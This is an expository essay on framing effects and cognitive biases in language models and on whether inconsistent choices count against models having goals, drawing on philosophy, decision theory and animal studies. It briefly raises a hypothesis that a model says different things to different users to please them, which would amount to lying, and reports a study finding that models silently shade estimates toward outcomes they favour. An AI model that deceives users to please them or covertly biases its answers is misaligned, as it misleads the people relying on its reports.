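Jev answered famous and less famous versions of the same problem very differently, which is a reason to trust new scenarios like these more than the textbook ones. One textbook problem asks whether someone is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered it correctly in all 500 runs, but answered a rewritten version wrongly in all 500. Across 30 further variants it was wrong 54 percent of the time, with nine variants wrong in every run and eleven right in every run. Jev did better than people on questions about sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered, and declined to put more money into a failing project in all 2,000 answers. Bose also found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, while the effect in people is about 35 points.

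### Moral dilemmas

Moral choices produce some of the clearest cases in which models are more biased than people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared a representative sample of 285 Americans with models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some prompts asked the model for advice, and others asked it to answer as a study participant. In dilemmas that pitted self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people, which is hardly a mistake. The other dilemmas pitted a calculation of costs and benefits against a moral rule. In these, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act.

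Cheung and colleagues repeated the result with 490 new participants and found a second bias, which the people did not share. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". Suppose a doctor could continue or stop a treatment. Someone who favors continuing will answer "yes" to "Should the doctor continue?" and "no" to "Should the doctor stop?". A model that tends to say "no" may answer "no" to both, and so recommend stopping in one conversation and continuing in the other because the question was worded differently. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the patterns held across models, types of prompt and types of dilemma.

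This is a framing effect in the strict sense, but it differs from the human one and complicates the comparison on omission bias. If dilemmas are usually worded so that "no" means "don't act", a preference for the word "no" and a preference for inaction produce the same answers, and only questions worded both ways can separate them. Cheung and colleagues did vary the wording and still found the omission bias. Earlier studies of models' moral judgments were often less careful. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed that the way these studies presented the options had distorted their results. Relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change a model's answers. Oh and Demberg concluded that the earlier findings about how models judge moral questions are not valid.

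## The view that framing sensitivity counts against having goals

A model that takes the sure program when the options describe survivors, and gambles when they describe deaths, seems to respond to the wording rather than to what happens to the 600 people. Some philosophers have grounds to deny that such a model has goals at all. On a long-standing view, having beliefs and desires means behaving in a way that beliefs and desires make sense of. Choices that change when the same options are described differently are hard to make sense of in those terms.

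### Beliefs and desires as a package

Someone who leaves the house with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want to return the umbrella to a friend. A single action fits many combinations of belief and desire, and observers narrow them down by looking at what else the person does. In 1984, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other, as Goldstein and Levinstein recount in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Roughly, to desire something is to tend to act so that it would come about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act so that one's desires would be satisfied if that belief and one's others were true. On these definitions, nobody can attribute a desire without also attributing beliefs.

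Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best-known defenders of this approach, called interpretationism. For an interpretationist, whether a creature has beliefs and desires depends on whether they best explain what it does, and not directly on what goes on inside it. Explaining behavior this way requires some coherence, because if any action could follow from a given belief and desire, no action would be evidence for or against them. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces Davidson's version of the requirement to his method of asking how an interpreter starting from nothing could work out what a stranger thinks. According to O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, Davidson held that a good proportion of a thinker's beliefs must be rational, and that being rational includes being logically consistent.

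O'Brien thinks this requirement is too strict. He imagines a community whose moral code presses people to believe whatever anyone tells them, so they hold contradictory beliefs on many subjects. We can still understand them because we know about the code. If he is right, a thinker can be very inconsistent and still intelligible, provided that what the thinker cares about explains the inconsistency.

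### How much coherence a believer needs

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational a creature has to be to count as having beliefs and desires, and argues that philosophers had set the standard too high for any human to meet. He starts from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and the opponent runs to the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he knew that she wanted to keep it and believed that fire would destroy it. If she would have run at the word "fire" but stayed in her chair had Watson shouted that the room was burning, Holmes could have predicted very little from her desire to keep the photograph. The worry about framing and goals is that if the wording settles the choice, the goal no longer helps to predict it.

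Cherniak compared three standards. Under the assent theory, a creature believes whatever it would affirm, and its beliefs need not fit together or guide its actions. This theory makes no predictions, so it can't explain how Holmes succeeded. Anyone who asks a chatbot what it wants and takes the reply as its goal is relying on something like the assent theory. Ideal rationality requires a creature to do everything that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. People forget things and have limited time and memory, so nobody would meet this standard. Cherniak points out that even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would fail, because it would still be finite.

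Cherniak's condition of minimal rationality requires a creature with beliefs and desires to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions they make appropriate. It must also not attempt too many inappropriate ones. Otherwise a creature that acted at random would, given enough time, qualify as having any beliefs and desires at all. The creature must also draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs. Suppose someone who lives below a dam believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining, but never concludes that the dam will break. She can't act on what she believes. If all her thinking were like this, Cherniak would deny that she had beliefs.

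By this standard, a creature can show a framing effect and still have goals. A student who doesn't notice that saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400 has missed one useful inference. Framing effects would count against a creature's having goals only if they were so widespread that most of its choices didn't serve anything it could be said to want.

### What description-dependent choice costs

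Decision theorists have a more practical objection: a trader could exploit an agent whose choices depend on how the options are described. Suppose an agent holds the gamble in the previous section's problem, where the options are a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. A trader describes both options as gains on $1,000, so the agent prefers the sure amount and pays one dollar to swap. The trader then describes the same options as losses from $2,000, so the agent prefers the gamble and pays one dollar to swap back. The agent holds the same gamble as before but has lost two dollars, and after fifty rounds it has lost $100.

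Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. The equivalent for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a test for one kind of Dutch book, which checks whether a model gives an event the same probability however it is described. If a model gives an event a probability of 40 percent under one description and 60 percent under another, a bettor can buy a $100 bet on it from the model for $40, sell it back for $60, and keep $20 whether or not the event happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from such losses exactly when it obeys the laws of probability, a theorem Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*.

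The pump works only if the agent values the swap at more than a dollar and treats each offer as new. Most people would notice the pattern by the second or third round, but a model that gets each offer in a fresh conversation cannot. The agent must also prefer more money to less, since losing a dollar doesn't harm an agent that doesn't care about money. The pump therefore shows that the agent has no fixed ranking of the two options, but it can't prove that the agent has no preferences.

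### Goldstein's argument from next-word prediction

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models can't avoid losses like these, however much computing power is used to train them, because of how they choose words. On the standard account, an agent works out how well each possible act would satisfy its desires, given its beliefs, and takes the best one. A model choosing between A and B picks the description of an act that is most likely to come next in the text. Goldstein argues that probabilities of text can't serve as values. For instance, if A and B can't both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, but its expected value is a weighted average of their values.

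He first assumes, seemingly in the model's favor, that its probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning they depend on what a sentence means and not on how it is worded. For example, the probability of "yes" in reply to "Is A true?" must equal the probability of "no" in reply to "Is A not true?". He also assumes that the model is uncertain. In his example, it divides its probability among three views about how likely A and B are.

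| View | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is consistent, because its chance of A or B is the sum of its chance of A and its chance of B. Suppose the model always gives its most likely answer and gets each question in a separate conversation. It answers 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B, because view 1 has the most weight. When asked for the chance of A or B, it answers 30 percent, because views 2 and 3 agree on that figure and together outweigh view 1.

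If the model bets at these prices, it pays $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A happens and $40 for one that returns $100 if B happens, and it sells a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens, because it must pay out on the third bet anything it wins on the first two. Goldstein says a person with the same uncertainty would average the three views and give 21, 25 and 46 percent, so that the first two add up to the third.

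Preferences go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C (best first) and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. Rankings with A above B have a combined probability of 0.6, so the model chooses A over B. Rankings with B above C also total 0.6, as do rankings with C above A. The model therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for a series of swaps that returns it to the option it started with. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in voting in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of possible rankings.

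Chatbots usually sample their answers at random from the model's probabilities, so their choices can form a cycle even when the most likely answers are consistent. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent of the time and A over C 90 percent of the time. Its most likely answers rank A first, B second and C third. But if it makes the three choices independently, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 6.4 percent. It picks the reverse cycle, B over A, C over B and A over C, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 3.6 percent, so 10 percent of such sets of choices are cycles. A trader can repeat a refused offer at no cost. If the price doesn't change the odds, the model will agree to give up A for C after about ten offers on average.

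Goldstein doesn't think every inconsistency rules out beliefs and desires, since he accepts that people are inconsistent too and that their preferences may sometimes be circular. Psychologists explain human inconsistency by describing people as roughly pursuing what they want, subject to random error and a number of specific biases, whereas he thinks a model's inconsistencies are what one should expect from a system that follows its probabilities over text rather than from one that pursues goals imperfectly.

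### How far the argument reaches

The proof depends on the model being uncertain enough. If one ranking has more than half of the probability, a model that gives its likeliest answer will follow that ranking in every pairwise choice, so its preferences won't form a cycle. Goldstein states the same condition for the betting example. He expects models to stay uncertain because they learn to predict text written by people who disagree. That is a fair description of pretraining, but post-training often rewards particular answers and can make a model choose the same option almost every time, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did under gain wording. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports that when gpt-oss-120B was asked for the same forecasts five times, 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five runs, though its probabilities were still inconsistent with one another.

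The assumption of semantic coherence is a bigger problem for applying the proof to framing. A model with a framing effect gives different probabilities to answers that mean the same thing, so it already breaks the assumption. Llama 4 Maverick's near-total switch on the disease problem, for instance, is a separate failure from those caused by sampling or by the mechanism in Goldstein's examples. It is arguably a worse one, because better sampling wouldn't fix it. Goldstein does consider models that give up semantic coherence, but the kind he has in mind adjusts some of its probabilities to keep its answers consistent, whereas a framing effect makes them inconsistent.

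People also choose with some randomness, which economists usually describe with the random utility model. In this model, each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the person takes the option with the highest total. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the rule a language model uses to pick its next word has exactly this form. If u is the model's internal score for a word and τ is the temperature, the probability of word i is exp(u_i/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all words j. This is the same as choosing the word with the highest u_i + τε_i, where ε_i is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Sampling therefore doesn't separate models from agents, since a person who fits the random utility model and forgets each choice would make cyclic choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, just as often.

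However, the formula doesn't show that the scores are values, because any set of positive probabilities can be written this way for some scores. The scores behave like values only if they stay the same when nothing relevant changes. Buchanan and Foster found that adding an obviously worse third asset changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two, even though the models' rankings were almost always consistent.

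The other difficulty is that some models now behave very much as though they have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of coding agents that break a task into parts, write and test code across several files, and try something else when a plan fails. This behavior comes close to having a goal in the minimal sense. It also falls outside Goldstein's proof, which concerns questions asked in separate conversations. He accepts that within one conversation a model can see its earlier answers and keep its later ones consistent with them.

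Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations. A coding agent's goal comes from the user's instructions, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behavior is the product of pretraining, post-training and several sets of instructions with no clear order of priority. The first seems weak, since an employee can have a goal that came from a manager. The lack of memory matters more, because it limits how long any goal can last.

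### Instability across prompts

Goldstein and Levinstein describe instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Small changes to a question can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. The problem also arises for philosophers who identify beliefs with internal states that represent the world. Researchers can inspect a model's internal states far more closely than a person's, but it is doubtful that those states count as beliefs if they don't guide behavior consistently across prompts.

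They suggest two replies, without endorsing either. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, such as winning at chess in one and writing a good poem in another. The other is that the model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. If so, unstable answers would be a sign of lying, not of having no beliefs.

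The idea that a model has a steady wish to please needs to predict more than it has so far. It could explain why a model agrees with whatever opinion a user expresses. It is much less clear why someone who writes "400 people will die" would be more pleased by a gamble than someone who writes "200 people will be saved". Unless the idea predicts which way the answers will shift, it fits any behavior, which is the fault Cherniak found in theories with no requirement of rationality.

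### Where the threshold lies

None of these philosophers gives a figure for how much coherence is enough. Davidson's "good proportion" and Cherniak's "some, but not necessarily all" are both vague. Goldstein leaves the required level open, but suggests that it might be sufficient for a model to be coherent at least as often as people are, and proposes building a benchmark to measure this.

The human rate would give mixed results as a benchmark. All six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested on the disease problem were more sensitive to wording than the average person, so they would fail. GPT-4 was better than clinicians at working out the probability of a disease from a test result, so it would pass. The verdict would depend on how the benchmark combined such tasks, and problems that psychologists designed to elicit errors don't represent everyday choices well. Falling short wouldn't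 settle the matter either, since Goldstein offers the human rate as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Measuring incoherence is easier than setting a threshold for it. Andrews, for instance, uses the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee, which is zero when the probabilities are coherent. But nothing in the theory determines how large that profit must be before a system no longer counts as having beliefs.

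Interpretationism does suggest another, comparative threshold. If beliefs and desires are whatever best explains behavior, we should attribute a goal to a model when doing so predicts its choices better than the alternatives do. In the disease problem, the wording predicts Llama 4 Maverick's choice far better than any guess about whether it prefers certainty or risk, so there is little reason to credit it with a preference between the two programs. When a coding agent's third attempt has just failed, the guess that it is trying to make the tests pass predicts a fourth attempt, and the exact wording of the request predicts much less.

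## The view that biased agents can still have goals

People also change their choices when the wording changes, and nobody concludes that people want nothing. A student who picks the sure program after reading about survivors, and would have gambled after reading about deaths, still wants to pass her exams. Philosophers who think that language models may have goals often appeal to human failings of this kind. Applied to framing, the parity argument has four steps:

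1. People's choices shift when the description of the options changes.
2. People have goals.
3. So something can shift its choices with the description and still have goals.
4. So when a language model shifts its choices with the description, this alone does not rule out that the model has goals.

One agent that has goals and whose choices shift with framing is a counterexample to the rule that no such agent exists, so the argument doesn't depend on whether models resemble people. The argument is rather narrow, because anyone who accepts Cherniak's minimal rationality already allows that a creature can miss some inferences and still have desires. It mainly shows that failing one framing test isn't enough to conclude that an agent has no goals.

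### Why shared biases are not yet evidence of goals

The parity argument doesn't imply that a model's human-like mistakes are evidence that it has human-like goals. A fact supports a hypothesis only if the fact is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has goals. They also think that 60 percent of systems with goals would shift with the wording, and that 90 percent of systems without goals would. When they learn that the model shifts, their estimate should fall to 40 percent, because 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.45) = 0.4. If the two percentages were equal, the estimate would stay at 50 percent, and if they were swapped, it would rise to 60 percent. The parity argument shows only that some systems with goals shift, so a framing effect could be evidence for goals, evidence against them,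 or neither.

A very simple program could show the human framing effect on the disease problem without any desire to save lives. For example, a spreadsheet could calculate the value of each option using the value formula from prospect theory and pick the option with the higher value.

### Mistakes and missing capacities

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend the general idea behind the parity argument at length. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and they call the inference from poor performance to the absence of a capacity the "performance–existence fallacy". Their favorite example is children. An eight-year-old will contradict himself, make things up and walk away in the middle of a question, yet nobody doubts that he has beliefs and wishes. They say that critics who object to the idea that models have mental lives should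 first check whether the same objection would count against ordinary people having them.

Cappelen and Dever discuss invented facts, bad plans for stacking blocks and fragile reasoning, but not framing tasks. Their closest case is the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. ChatGPT solved it. When they changed the puzzle so that the boat could hold everything, ChatGPT gave the same laborious solution. This is the reverse of a framing effect, because the facts changed but ChatGPT kept the answer that went with the familiar wording. When told to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, ChatGPT put everything in the boat. Cappelen and Dever compare ChatGPT to a student who reads too quickly and answers the question he expected.

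The same excuse doesn't obviously cover framing, since telling models to think like a rational investor barely helped in the tests by Bini and colleagues. Rewriting the question helped more, with Zhang and colleagues removing most of the changes in advice by putting the probabilities into one standard form. So in some cases a model seems able to give consistent answers once someone standardizes the wording, much as people choose better once they see the calculations worked out.

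Cappelen and Dever accept that an agent can perform too poorly to be credited with a capacity. A runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes, for example, has no serious claim to be an Olympic-standard runner. But they think that any threshold that excludes ordinary people must be wrong, and that critics who say models fall below the human level need to explain which tasks set that level. An eight-year-old's planning looks excellent if the task is to eat a candy bar, but hopeless if the task is hard enough.

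A critic could instead object that models make errors no person would make. Cheung and colleagues found that models tend to answer "no" both to continuing a treatment and to stopping it, which looks like such an error. Cappelen and Dever reply that every system has conditions in which it works normally. People see a hollow mask as a bulging face because human vision developed among faces that bulge, and we don't conclude from this illusion that people can't see. A model's training may set different normal conditions, which would make its errors look strange to people. This reply is reasonable up to a point, but a defender could use it to excuse any failure by calling the conditions abnormal afterward. To be convincing, it needs an account of the model's normal conditions that predicts new failures. Cappelen and Dever do limit their view, denying that ELIZA, a simple conversation program from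 the 1960s, had the abilities it seemed to have, because its responses were so inflexible.

The main precedent for this view is the research that Kahneman and Tversky began. It showed that people rely on shortcuts that usually work but sometimes fail badly, and nobody took it to show that people have no minds. Cappelen and Dever come closest to the stronger claim that errors can reveal mental states when they remark that some errors presuppose them. For example, someone who commits the sunk cost fallacy must have desires and intentions that influence the decision. That is true of a person who keeps putting money into a failing business. But a model that recommends more spending in a short written story has invested nothing of its own, and saying that it commits the fallacy in the full sense assumes the desires that the example was meant to reveal.

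Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, apply the point to anchoring, loss aversion and similar biases. They examine a common argument that models lack a capacity, comparing it to a tutor's doubts about a student. The student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, so the tutor suspects memorized answers. Grzankowski and colleagues think this reasoning is sound in principle, but only when there is no better explanation of the failure. They distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on an occasion. For example, models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive text in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" and have no direct access to the letters, so the error reflects a limit on their input more than an inability to count.

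People's biases can have explanations of this kind too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and early or smaller language models often did the same. In both cases the question seems to trigger a stored answer before the name is checked. Grzankowski and colleagues call such parallels only suggestive, and they grant that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a system lacks a capacity.

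### "Just" a text predictor

Some critics base their argument on how models work rather than on their errors. They say a model's choice between two disease programs can't express a goal because the model is just predicting the next word. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that this argument depends entirely on the word "just", since critics rarely name the capacity that a next-word predictor must lack or explain why predicting words excludes it. By the same reasoning, people are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple training objective can produce a complicated system with objectives of its own. Hussain and colleagues also mention differences between evolution and model training, including that the world in which people evolved may have been richer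 than text from the internet.

They ask critics to be consistent. If people also make a mistake so elementary that it seems to discredit a model, critics should either count it against people too or explain the difference. Their rebuttal offers no positive argument that models think, as they state plainly. It therefore supports the parity argument's cautious conclusion but does not support inferring goals from shared mistakes.

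### Preferences that people make up when asked

Paul Slovic and other psychologists concluded that people often have no settled preference and construct one when asked. This helps explain framing effects, which would be hard to explain except as misreading if people simply read their preferences off a complete list. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, such as a 35 in 36 chance of $4 and an 11 in 36 chance of $16. Many people chose the likelier win but asked for a higher price to sell the other bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. On this account, people use whatever the question makes prominent, which is the chance of winning when they choose and the dollar amount when they name a price.

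On this account, people can be subject to framing effects and still have goals, because a goal can stay steady while the preference someone builds from it varies with the question. The casino gamblers had no fixed ranking of the two bets, but they wanted to win money and would not have swapped either bet for one with the same odds and a smaller prize. The goal is easiest to see when one option is plainly better, and wording has the most influence when the options are close or hard to compare.

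In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman recounts a half-serious exchange in which an audience won't let a speaker use the word "beliefs" for a model's reported probabilities. The speaker replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how they are asked and often break the rules of probability. The reply is fair but limited, because psychologists who say that people construct their preferences don't infer people's aims from the inconsistent answers. They assume people have aims because so much other evidence about people supports it.

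### Monkeys, starlings and slime molds

Capuchin monkeys show a framing effect, which they can't have picked up from books. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, taught capuchins to buy food with small metal discs, then gave five of them a choice between two traders. One trader showed one piece of apple and, half the time, added another. The other showed two pieces and, half the time, took one away. Both gave a piece and a half on average, but the monkeys made 71 percent of their trades with the trader who showed one piece. When both traders always gave one piece, but one of them first showed two, the monkeys made 79 percent of their trades with the trader who showed only one.

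The same monkeys were clearly trying to get food. Given a choice between a trader who always gave one piece and a trader who showed two and gave either one or two, they chose the second in 87 percent of trades, even though that trader often took a piece away. The traders swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey had to keep switching sides to stay with the same one. In an earlier test, when the price of apples halved, two of three monkeys spent a larger share of their discs on apples. This behavior fits the minimal definition of a goal, because the monkeys adjusted their trades to get more food when the offers changed. Chen and colleagues concluded that the expected amount of food mattered much more to the monkeys than how it was presented. Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008), in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, found another human bias in these five animals. The monkeys required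 far more in exchange for a food they already held than a treat they liked equally well.

Five captive monkeys are a small sample, and the experiment only loosely matches the disease problem, because the monkeys watched a real piece of apple disappear and didn't receive a second description of the same event. Kühberger notes that experimenters frame choices for animals by changing what the animals expect, but frame them for people with words. He also lists expectation-based framing effects in bonobos, chimpanzees and rats.

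The evidence from starlings is more doubtful. In a 2002 experiment by Barnaby Marsh and Alex Kacelnik, 14 birds chose between a key that always gave four food pellets and a key that gave two or six with equal probability. Most of the time, the birds pecked at other keys that always gave one pellet (in one condition) or seven (in the other). Four pellets should look like a gain to a bird used to one and like a loss to a bird used to seven. When used to seven, 12 of the 14 birds preferred the variable key, as prospect theory predicts. When used to one, 8 of the 14 preferred the fixed key, which could easily be chance.

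In *Gains v. losses, or context dependence generated by confusion?*, Houston and Wiesner (2020) explain the shift without appealing to gains or losses. They assume that a bird wants as much food as possible, remembers amounts imprecisely and sometimes confuses a key with the usual one. A bird that mistakes the variable key for the seven-pellet key will nearly always prefer it to four pellets. A bird that mistakes the fixed key for the seven-pellet key may still choose the variable one, because it can remember six pellets as more than seven. Overall, the confusion favors the variable key. Their model reproduces the direction of the effect but not its full size. If they are right, the starlings are a good example for the parity argument, because a constant goal and a faulty memory would together produce the inconsistent choices.

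Inconsistent choices can even serve a goal. According to *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate may still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because its current options help predict what it will find next. Some other cases may be artifacts. *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004) describes work by Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik, who suspect that some experiments made animals look irrational by accidentally putting them in different physiological states.

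Similar effects appear in organisms that are much harder to credit with desires. The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that creeps toward food and away from light. Carleton University's *beware of the blob* describes an experiment by Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman in which slime molds found 5 percent oatmeal under ultraviolet light about as attractive as 3 percent oatmeal in the dark. When the researchers added a dish of 1 percent oatmeal in the dark, the slime molds shifted toward the 3 percent dish, a decoy effect in an organism without a nervous system. The worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, can have circular preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports doses of three odors at which worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.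 The title attributes this to effects inside single sensory neurons.

A decoy effect is not evidence that an agent has goals. If it were, slime molds, which show the effect, would be more likely to have goals than some ant colonies. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that house-hunting colonies of *Temnothorax* ants are immune to this kind of irrationality in some situations. But slime molds are not a clear case of bias without goals either. In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, Reid (2023) reviews experiments in which they find the shortest path through a maze or escape a U-shaped trap between them and a sugar source, and he is willing to describe this as cognition. On the minimal definition, a slime mold may well have the goal of reaching food, but the evidence for this is that it finds another route when a wall blocks it, not that it shows a decoy effect.

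### Similar answers, different processes

In a later essay, *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (2026), Hullman criticizes the reasoning behind many comparisons between people and models. The defense holds that people can't fully report their own reasoning or intentions, so it is unfair to expect models to do so. Hullman answers that two outputs may look alike even when there is no solid reason to think similar processes produced them. She adds that people have words such as "desire" and "intention" partly because they notice, from the inside, a difference between wanting something and going through the motions. Her essay isn't about framing effects, and she doesn't ask anyone to stop using these words for machines.

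Her criticism is a strong objection to inferring shared goals from shared biases, because that inference requires some similarity in the underlying processes. It doesn't defeat the parity argument itself, which uses people only as a counterexample to a general rule. The counterexample holds whether or not models work as people do. Her point about inner experience is separate. If desire requires feeling, then a model without feelings has no desires however consistently it chooses, and framing tests are irrelevant for both sides. The minimal definition of a goal doesn't require feeling, so we can test whether models have goals, but it leaves out something that many people mean by wanting.

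Another objection is that we have evidence of people's goals that doesn't depend on choice tests. If a woman studies medicine for six years, gets frightened before her exams and goes without sleep to pass them, we have ample evidence that she wants to be a doctor, and no answer she gives to the disease problem could outweigh it. She also gets hungry and acts on it. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that with another person, met face to face, "we have a lot more to go on", though they doubt that having a body matters in principle. The objection is correct, and it reveals an asymmetry in the parity argument. This other evidence makes it safe to assume that people have goals, but the argument supplies no such evidence for models. It can therefore defend the claim that a model has goals but can't establish it.

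Models may also shift more than people do. All six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested on the disease problem did, and *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which training models to follow instructions sometimes made them more sensitive to framing. But a group average hides how far individuals shift. By the estimate from the 1981 experiment, at least half of the students would have switched between the two versions, which is as far as anyone can shift on one problem, yet they had goals. A defender of goals in models should worry more about how many of a model's choices depend on wording. A person who switches on the disease problem behaves predictably in most of the rest of life, whereas a system whose every choice followed the wording would leave nothing for a goal to explain. The size of the gap on one problem can't settle which of these a model resembles. Even a gap of zero wouldn't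 help much, since a program that compares average payoffs also ignores the wording without wanting anything.

### What a model would have to show

People are persuaded that the capuchins have goals because the animals pursue one result by different means when circumstances change, and we would need the same kind of evidence for a model. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports roughly this test. The researchers ask a model to estimate a quantity and tell it that they will donate to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. They then swap the sides. A model that merely tends to guess high will do so both times, but one whose estimates rise when a high number helps the good cause and fall when a low number does is making opposite errors that favor the same outcome. The paper concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "An LLM's Answers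 Are Silently Shaped by Its Own Values".

The researchers tested how much the bias depended on the note by running eleven versions of it on four models, two from Anthropic's Claude Opus series and one each from OpenAI and Google. Five of the versions set one well-known charity against another. These versions change the stakes as well as the wording, so they can show whether a bias toward good outcomes persists when the details change, but they don't test description invariance. Such persistence is closer to what a goal requires. A bias that persisted would still be open to the imitation objection, since people also shade their estimates in favor of causes they like.

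The disease problem could become a test of the same sort. An experimenter could put a model in charge of a simulated outbreak, describe the programs' outcomes as survivors in some runs and deaths in others, and make the program it chooses fail partway through. The model might choose differently under the two wordings but, in both cases, look for another vaccine supplier, move doses to where they would save more people, and give up its first plan when a better one appeared. Its preference between the programs would then depend on the wording, but its goal of reducing deaths would not.

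## The view that models only imitate human biases

According to the imitation objection, language models copy their biases from the human text they learn to predict, so those biases reveal no preferences of the models' own. That text is full of people who play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses. Even if a model's bias persists when the details of a problem change, the model could still have learned the whole pattern from people.

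Critics who say that models only imitate human biases disagree about what the models imitate. On some versions of this view, the bias would still be the model's own.

### What a model might be imitating

In the simplest version of this view, a model copies human choices. Its training text contains shoppers, investors and patients explaining what they chose, and a model that predicts such text well will tend to choose as they did. Yechiam and Tarabeih sum this up as "LLM see, LLM do". In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine a broader view they call bibliotechnism, according to which models, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on information but can't create any. They first defend it, arguing that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from human text, but they think it has more trouble with cases where a model uses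 a new name for a new thing.

A bias copied from people's choices could still be the model's own in a limited sense. The model would tend to choose one way, even in situations that nobody has written about, and such a disposition is one of the two meanings of "preference". Whether the tendency reflects any evaluation is a separate question.

The copying is also far from exact. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 psychology experiments, mostly on commonsense reasoning. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers explained 59 percent of the variation in people's average answers, while one group of people's average answers explained about 93 percent of the variation in another group's.

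A second idea is that the model repeats accounts of the experiments from its training data. It may complete the disease problem from memory, as a person completes a proverb. In that case the model has learned a famous result but has no bias, and the effect should disappear when the problem is unrecognizable.

Recent models recognize too few published studies for this explanation to be the whole story. When Wu and colleagues showed models the materials of published experiments and asked for the papers' titles, the most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, named 29 of 175. The accuracy of its title guesses did not correlate significantly with how well its answers matched people's. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported remembering 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled were close to the real ones. *Predicting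 Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o predicted results best for papers from 2024, which were published after its training data ended.

However, the disease problem is much better known than most of these studies, and a model may have learned a result without being able to name the paper. Direct checks are rare. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

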